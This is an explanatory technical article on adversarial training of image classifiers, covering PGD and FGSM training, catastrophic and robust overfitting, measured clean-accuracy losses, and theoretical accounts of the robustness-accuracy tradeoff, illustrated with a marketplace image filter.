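The worst change to an image, δ, depends on the weights, so it shifts whenever they do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the weight update doesn't need a correction for this shift when the theorem's conditions hold. The gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with δ held fixed at its worst value, because δ is already at a maximum, where a tiny permitted shift has almost no effect on the loss.

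A model with one weight is enough to check this. Let the loss be (θ + δ)², with δ anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. At θ = 0.5, the worst δ is 0.1 and the loss is 0.36. For positive θ, the worst-case loss is (θ + 0.1)², whose slope at 0.5 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Holding δ at 0.1 and differentiating the original loss also gives 1.2. Training on the unaltered input would use a slope of 1.0, which is the slope of θ² rather than of the worst-case loss.

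Real networks meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. Their loss has corners because common components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, aren't smooth. Mądry and colleagues reply that training almost never lands exactly on a corner, which seems fair. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the worst change in S. The update then lowers the loss at the change PGD found but may leave a worse one in place.

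Ties between equally bad changes are another problem. In the one-weight example, changes of 0.1 and −0.1 are equally bad at θ = 0. A program that finds 0.1 computes a slope of 0.2 and lowers θ, which raises the loss at −0.1. This contradicts a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues, that any worst change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem itself gives a plain gradient only when there is a single worst change.

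The evidence for the method is therefore largely experimental. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Their experiments couldn't rule out a rare point with much higher loss, but the conjecture has held up fairly well for their own model. The stronger attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard lowered its robust accuracy by less than two percentage points.

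### The founding experiment

Mądry and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard one and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each network three times, once on ordinary images, once on FGSM examples and once on PGD examples. The perturbation limit was 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm throughout. PGD training used seven steps of 2/255 from a random start, and the hardest test used 20 steps.

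| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Only the networks trained on PGD examples kept any useful accuracy under the strong PGD attack. The wide network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered images and 90.3% of unaltered ones, but it got every image wrong under PGD. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes and makes them in a very uniform way, so the network can learn to identify the label from the alteration, which researchers call label leaking.

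Network size also mattered. Widening the network raised the PGD-trained model's clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and its robust accuracy by 2.1. In parallel experiments on handwritten digits, the smallest networks could learn the task from ordinary images, but gave the same answer for every image when trained on PGD examples. A robust classifier has to keep a box of altered images around each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the training images alone. A developer whose small model fails under adversarial training should try a larger one before giving up on the method.

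### The cost, and cheaper methods

Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. An update with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, or about 8 times as much for seven steps and twice as much for one. Goodwin and colleagues measured similar ratios on CIFAR-10 with two graphics processors. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, one-step training 2.9 hours and seven-step training 9.1 hours. If the marketplace needs ten hours to train its filter in the ordinary way, it should plan for about 80 hours of seven-step training for each model it wants to compare.

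"Free" adversarial training, a 2019 method from Shafahi and colleagues, reduces computation by getting the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from the same backward pass. It updates the pixels and weights together, and repeats each batch several times so that the changes to the pixels can build up.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM and modified it slightly to start from a random point in the permitted range, take one step of 10/255 and cut the result back to within 8/255 of the original. They added two general training speedups: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. The combination trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes on one graphics processor, while the original code from Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours on the same hardware.

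Most of that saving came from general speed-ups rather than from FGSM. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes, so using a single step made training less than three times as fast. Wong and colleagues describe FGSM training with a random start as being as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD, but in Wong and colleagues' own longer runs, PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best FGSM variant reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Goodwin and colleagues found a similar pattern under the ℓ2 norm, where one-step training did slightly better than seven-step training against small changes and worse against large ones.

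On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a model to about 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 12 hours, while "free" training took 52 hours to reach similar accuracy. With large datasets, a team may train a robust model only if it can save this much time.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through some single-step training runs, Wong and colleagues saw accuracy under PGD fall to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while the model remained robust to FGSM. They named this catastrophic overfitting and could produce it by removing the random start or by raising the step size to 16/255. The two resulting models had over 85% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

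Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around epoch 23 of an FGSM run on CIFAR-10.

| Measured on the test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A team that logs only robust accuracy against the attack it trains on would see that number double, and might mistake this for a real improvement. Tracking clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it usually holds steady or rises.

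Gradient alignment compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After the collapse, the gradient at the original image gives almost no information about where the loss is high elsewhere in the permitted range. One long step in that direction lands on a harmless image, so the model is in effect training on unattacked data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with FGSM changes of different sizes. The model's accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

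The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the model to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every change set to exactly +8/255 or −8/255, which removed the intermediate sizes. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so that kind of variety can't be essential. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change shorter, and FGSM is more accurate over short distances. FGSM with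 a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

A random start also gives only partial protection. In the same study, it prevented collapse up to a budget of 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer CIFAR-10 runs, a random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

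The basic precaution is to run a multi-step attack on a few images after every epoch. Wong and colleagues used five-step PGD on a single training batch and stopped training when accuracy against the attack suddenly fell. Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't fix the training method. The model trained without a random start kept 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended so soon.

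Other remedies let training continue:

- GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty for poorly aligned gradients. It prevented collapse even at a budget of 32/255 and, in a separate test, over 200 epochs. However, it makes FGSM training about three times slower, which uses up most of the saving.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurs. The model then recovers, sometimes repeatedly in one run.
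- Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found that images with large gradients set off the collapse first. They give those images smaller steps and the rest larger ones, at almost no extra cost.

Work from 2026 has reduced the computation needed to warn of failure and made recovery more reliable. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that produced the attack with the gradient from the weight update that follows. Training computes both anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, the measure began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their method, SORA, uses the same information to shorten the attack step when the loss surface becomes too curved.

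They also tested fast methods on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images outside the usual datasets. Two earlier methods that work on CIFAR-10 finished with about 1.9% robust accuracy, while SORA reached 35.5%. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the gain to both randomly varying the changes and adapting their size, but their own comparison on PathMNIST mostly supports adapting the size. Removing the random variation lowered accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.2%. For the marketplace, a fast method's record on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on sellers' photos.

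In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the collapse at a much finer scale by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, updated after each batch to 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights. The averaged model's accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

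Pan then blended the averaged and current weights in different proportions. For pairs saved after the collapse, moving from the averaged to the current weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Because the loss barely changes along that path, training does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average.

The remedy is to replace the weights with their average when robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best so far. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. Even a one-epoch delay can make the reset fail. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already drifted, and the run ended at 7.9%.

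Pan combined the reset with an improved single-step method. Four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights, and each took 1.05 hours instead of about two. Without the reset, two of four runs had collapsed. Pan calculates that four successes are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights.

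Pan's results show that a multi-step check can miss the collapse if the attack is too weak. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the model. One collapsed run still scored high on the held-out images under the ten-step attack and failed only in the final test. A developer who uses single-step training should check with at least ten steps, train more than once from different random starting weights, and test the finished model with stronger attacks.

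The cause of the collapse is still unsettled. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the model forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a planted trigger. Both accounts could be compatible with Pan's, since they describe what the model has learned and Pan describes how its weights reached that state.

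### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training can also fail, but more slowly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate, and then declined to 48.6% by the end. The loss on altered training images kept falling during this decline, so the model was still getting better at resisting attacks on images it had trained on, even as it got worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

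They found the same decline on every dataset they tried, under both norms.

| Dataset | ℓ∞: best | ℓ∞: final | ℓ2: best | ℓ2: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The decline is surprising because deep networks in ordinary training usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, long after they have fitted the training data. Developers who expect the same from adversarial training will train a robust model for too long. The published model from Mądry and colleagues may be an example. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The repeated run's final accuracy of 48.6% under a ten-step attack falls between the two, which suggests the original model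 had also been trained past its peak accuracy under attack.

In training logs, catastrophic overfitting appears as a drop in accuracy under PGD to nearly zero within an epoch, on both training and test images. Robust overfitting develops over many epochs, as a widening gap between training and test accuracy under the same attack. A method that prevents one may not prevent the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, but test robustness still fell slightly when they trained for more than 30 epochs.

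The standard remedy is early stopping, which involves saving a copy of the weights after each epoch, measuring each copy's robust accuracy on images kept out of training, and using the best copy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images for this. The copy they selected had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best copy in the run. These figures come from a smaller network than the one in the table. Measuring robust accuracy on 1,000 images gives a result accurate to within about three points, which is precise enough to detect an eight-point fall.

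Rice and colleagues also tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting, but none of them, used alone, did better than early stopping. Penalising large weights gave a final robust accuracy of 44.8% or 47.0%, depending on the penalty. Masking part of each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made robust accuracy decline more gradually but also lowered its peak. Larger networks were more robust overall, but their robust accuracy also declined. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

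Early stopping also changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. TRADES, a method that weighs clean against adversarial loss, had appeared to be a substantial advance over PGD training, with 56.6% robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with plain PGD training, using the same network and test attack, just by choosing the best checkpoint. They chose it using the test images, which slightly inflates the result. However, they found that the TRADES figure depended on the same kind of choice, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they ran the training to the end.

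More recent work has reduced robust overfitting but not solved it. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, averaging the weights during training raises the score of multi-step training from 44.3% to 50.5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the min-max objective itself. In the usual version, the attacker raises the same loss that the developer lowers, although that loss is only a stand-in for the number of errors. The paper proposes that the attacker instead maximise the margin by which a wrong label beats the correct one, while the developer still minimises the loss. This eliminated robust overfitting in the paper's experiments. However, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, and early stopping and averaging as partial remedies.

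The marketplace should therefore save a copy of its filter after every epoch and score each copy on the tuning photos for all seven tuning scenarios. The best epoch may differ between scenarios, so the marketplace should keep several copies rather than only the one that scores highest against a single attack. It can't use the printout scenario to choose them, because that scenario is held out.

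## How much accuracy is lost, and why

Before the marketplace compares copies of its filter, it needs some idea of how much adversarial training will reduce clean accuracy. Papers on robust models seldom help, because they usually report the new model's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an undefended model. A reader who sees "84% clean accuracy" can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by two points or ten. In VanillaBench, published in July 2026, Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for the models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

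### The measured gap

VanillaBench compares each robust model with the most accurate undefended model on public leaderboards and with an undefended network of the same architecture (arrangement of layers). Where nobody had published an accuracy for the exact architecture, Bunzel used the accuracy of a closely related one. The gaps below are average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points.

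| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to same architecture, proxies included | Gap to same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
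| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing a robust model with the best undefended model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the gap also includes the difference between a leading architecture and an ordinary one. Comparisons between models with exactly the same architecture come closest to isolating the loss from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, losing 8 points from a starting accuracy of about 96% triples the number of errors, from roughly 4 in 100 to 12 in 100. Only two robust models are more accurate than the undefended model with the same architecture, each by about 0.4 points.

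Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies, and some of those for CIFAR-100 look wrong. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies 95.34% for the proxy. The paper gives that same accuracy for the proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar undefended network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high. The 14.0 points from exact matches are safer to use, though they come from only ten models.

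Other choices make the gap look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were trained on extra data, while the undefended networks of the same architecture generally were not. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used accuracies from an older training recipe rather than the improved one now available. VanillaBench also leaves out later methods, since its newest robust model dates from 2024.

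### Which classes lose most

Adversarial training lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes research in which it produced severe differences in both accuracy and robustness between groups of data. Giving the classes with worse results more weight in the loss function could reduce these differences, but the survey reports that adjusting these weights during training lowered overall performance.

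Accuracy probably falls most on classes that closely resemble another class. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 undefended ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones could generally be fooled by smaller changes. On its fitted curve, halving the error rate reduces the necessary ℓ∞ change by about 0.03. The paper suggests that a model gains accuracy by becoming sensitive to small details, such as those that distinguish one breed of dog from another, and that this sensitivity also makes it easier to fool. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity, so it should lower accuracy most where small details decide the label.

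The VanillaBench figures fit this account. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and budget as CIFAR-10, but it has a hundred classes instead of ten, and many of them are alike. Among exact matches, its accuracy loss is nearly twice as large. For the marketplace, the extra errors are more likely to occur on kitchen knives that resemble banned knives than on lamps. The marketplace's scenario for unusual but allowed goods should reveal these errors.

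### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

One explanation for the loss is that some of the information a model uses is accurate but easy to tamper with. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a simple task in which this makes a loss unavoidable. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and a list of features, which are numbers that carry information about the label. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. The rest are weak features. Suppose there are 900 of them, each with an average of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any single weak feature then matches the label only 54% of the time.

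Averaging the weak features removes most of the noise. The average still has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on this average.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.2 can move the average of each weak feature from +0.1 to −0.1. The average of all 900 then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8, so its sign doesn't change, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. Switching to that classifier lowers clean accuracy by 4.87 points and raises robust accuracy from 0.13% to 95%.

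No combination of the features can avoid this loss of accuracy. Consider inputs whose strong feature is positive but whose weak features look like those of a −1 example. In ordinary data, these are the 5% of −1 examples whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, the 95% of +1 examples whose strong feature is right look exactly the same. If the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, it gets the attacked examples right and the ordinary ones wrong, and if it answers −1 it does the reverse. Each percentage point of clean accuracy given up therefore adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The limit holds even for a classifier designed using the exact distribution of the data, so collecting more examples wouldn't help.

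It does depend on the budget, as the accuracies under attack show:

| Largest shift per feature | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.18% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.32% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50.00% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 95% |

If an attacker can shift each value by 0.02, a developer should keep the weak features. Using the strong feature alone is more robust only when the attacker's shift can exceed about 0.045.

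Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight to even slightly informative pixels, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the other pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Non-robust features in photographs

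The example shows what fragile information can do, but not whether photographs contain any. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this directly. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label. It is useful but non-robust if an attacker can reverse this tendency within the budget:

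E[ y · f(x) ] > 0, but E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

The weak features above meet this definition when the permitted shift is 0.2.

Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to see whether a model can learn from non-robust features alone. For example, they might slightly alter a photo of a dog until an undefended model classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new model on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photos.

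| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last version is the hardest, because everything a person can see in the pictures points consistently to the wrong answer. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a model that learns the shape of a dog will call real dogs cats. The new model still got 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 photos right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the small alterations, so they can't be meaningless noise.

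A second experiment removed the non-robust features instead. For each training photo, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained model represented it internally in nearly the same way as the photo. The adjusted image contained mostly features that this model used. Ordinary training on these images produced a model with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an undefended model to create the images, the model trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

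On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the model from using information that predicts the label. The account would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since networks trained on similar photos learn similar fragile features. Among five architectures, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were the most vulnerable to attacks computed on the original model.

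The experiments don't measure how much accuracy a model must lose without non-robust features. The 63.3% score is the accuracy those features gave by themselves, but robust features may supply much of the same information. Non-robust features also don't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They also point out that some tasks with non-robust features still have a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, which adversarial training finds and ordinary training doesn't.

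### Real classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust, and that the loss comes from current methods. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest image with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. It was three times the budget on SVHN and 36 times the budget used for restricted ImageNet, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and a few from restricted ImageNet.

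If classes are this far apart, a robust and accurate classifier must exist for these images. One such classifier assigns any picture to the class containing the nearest image. If an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 cat by 0.031, it is still at most 0.031 from the nearest cat and at least 0.181 from any image of another class, so it is still classified as a cat. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed lacks this separation, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features of the two labels overlap.

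This argument proves less than it may seem. Building the imagined classifier requires knowing every image in each class in advance, including those it will later have to classify. The ℓ∞ distance is also the largest difference among 3,072 values, so almost any two photos will be far apart, even two of the same cat. A new cat photo can therefore be far from every dog photo in the dataset and still be hard to recognise as a cat.

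*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which robust classifiers exist but can't reliably be learned from limited data. In each task, one input value always has the same sign as the label, so a learning algorithm can easily reach 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can flip that value. The other values also determine the label, and small changes to them don't hide which label is correct, so every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. However, the rule connecting those values to the label differs from task to task, and the examples provide too little information to determine it. Averaged over the tasks, any learning algorithm gets less than 51% robust accuracy, about as good as guessing.

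Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of training images correctly when they were unaltered and about 93% under attack. On test images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The undefended network's accuracy on unaltered images fell much less, from 100% on training images to 93.8% on test images. The robust network could evidently separate the images it had seen, but what it learned carried over poorly to new ones. This doesn't rule out an unavoidable loss, since a large enough network could also memorise the training examples in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

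Better generalisation recovered some of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, to plain adversarial training. On SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2%, still more than 8 points below the undefended network, and robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

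### Too little data, or too simple a model

If the trouble is generalisation, more data should help. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple task, robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or type of model. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), ordinary learning in that task takes a fixed number of examples, while an equally good robust classifier needs a number that grows with √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55. Real photos don't follow the simple task, so this figure doesn't predict how many times more photos a developer needs, but it suggests that a dataset large enough for ordinary training may be much too small for adversarial training.

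This explains poor robustness on new images more directly than it explains lost clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) helps explain the lost accuracy by showing that extra training examples can raise clean error even when every label is correct.

A small version of their argument has a model with three weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the weights. The developer has one training example, with inputs (0, 0, 1) and output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method picks the smallest, measured by straight-line length:

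(0, 0, 1)

The first weight is wrong by 1 and the others are right. The developer now adds an example with inputs (1, 1, 0), standing in for an altered input, and its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are:

(0.5, 0.5, 1)

The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the second input varies much more than the first in ordinary use, say with a variance of 10 rather than 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The model could represent the true rule, and the added example agreed with that rule. The error rose because there were too few examples to determine all the weights, and the training method chose poor values for the rest. Enough varied examples would eliminate the error.

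Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more of the labelled images, and they suggest that it would disappear with unlimited data. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but became harmful as the number of examples grew. The results may differ partly because resisting small changes is more useful for recognising digits than for recognising CIFAR-10 photos, where the benefit with few examples was weaker. Neither experiment can establish what would happen with unlimited data.

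A model may also be too simple to be robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which each input value equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 22,500 values, their sum leans toward the label by 450 on average, with a standard deviation of 150, so a classifier that adds them up is right about 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can move each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250, which easily reverses the answer. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier is vulnerable in this task. But a classifier that rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding undoes the attack completely and keeps its 99.87% accuracy.

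In this case, accuracy and robustness conflict because only linear classifiers are allowed, not because of the data. Nakkiran gives another task in which a robust classifier needs exponentially more computation than an ordinary one. Deep networks can memorise even randomly labelled images, so Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a lack of flexibility can't be the whole explanation. But a network that can memorise its training images can still be too small to learn a robust rule that works on new ones. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, widening the network raised clean accuracy about three times as much under adversarial training as under ordinary training.

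### Budgets that hide the true label

All these arguments assume that the permitted changes leave the correct label unchanged. If the permitted changes are too large, an attacker can turn an image of one class into one that could equally well belong to another. During adversarial training, the model then sees near-identical images with different labels and can't get both right. It learns to ignore the details that distinguish the classes, and it also ignores them in unaltered images.

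Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images with different labels. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart, so an attacker needs a budget of at least 0.106, or about 27/255, to turn both into the same picture. On SVHN, the corresponding minimum budget is about 12/255. The standard budget of 8/255 is below both, so for nearly all the images in these datasets, overlap between differently labeled images doesn't explain the measured loss of accuracy.

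A realistic budget carries more risk. Suppose the marketplace bans flick knives but allows folding knives, and in many photos the only visible difference is a small release button. A sticker covering 10% of the photo can hide the button, making the two kinds of knife look the same. A filter trained on such photos will either let flick knives through or flag legitimate folding knives, even in photos without stickers. A better training method can't restore information that the sticker has removed. The marketplace set its sticker budget by asking whether buyers could still recognise the goods, but a buyer may recognise a knife without being able to tell whether it is banned. The marketplace should check whether its own staff can still tell from the altered photos. If they can't, it should reduce the budget used in training or send such photos to staff.

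### Results from 2026

Three recent papers have made the theoretical dispute more precise but have not settled it. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) assume the model can draw any boundary between two classes, and compare the best boundary for clean accuracy with the best one for robust accuracy. Under fairly mild conditions on the data, the distance between the two is at most a constant times the perturbation budget ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Halving ε therefore halves the limit for smooth boundaries and reduces it by about 30% for those with corners.

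"Accuracy" in this paper means how close the boundaries are, not the share of correct answers. A small shift in the boundary should lose few correct answers, since the two labels are about equally likely near the best boundary. The result supports Nakkiran's view that flexible models can avoid much of the conflict, at least for small budgets, but it is little reassurance at the budgets used for images. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number of input values times the budget is 96, in a space where no value can change by more than 1. The finite-data version of the theorem requires at least (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, a number with nearly 7,000 digits for CIFAR-10.

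Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion in a different setting. The models are simplified transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They receive a few labelled examples as part of the input and must label a new one without changing their weights. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the clouds overlap. For independent features, the weight that the best robust classifier gives to feature i is proportional to:

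μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

Here μᵢ is how far the feature leans toward the label on average, λᵢ is its variance, and τ is zero without an attacker and rises with the attacker's budget. Without an attacker, a feature with a small μᵢ can have a large weight if its variance is very low. As τ grows, the weight depends less on the variance and more on the size of μᵢ.

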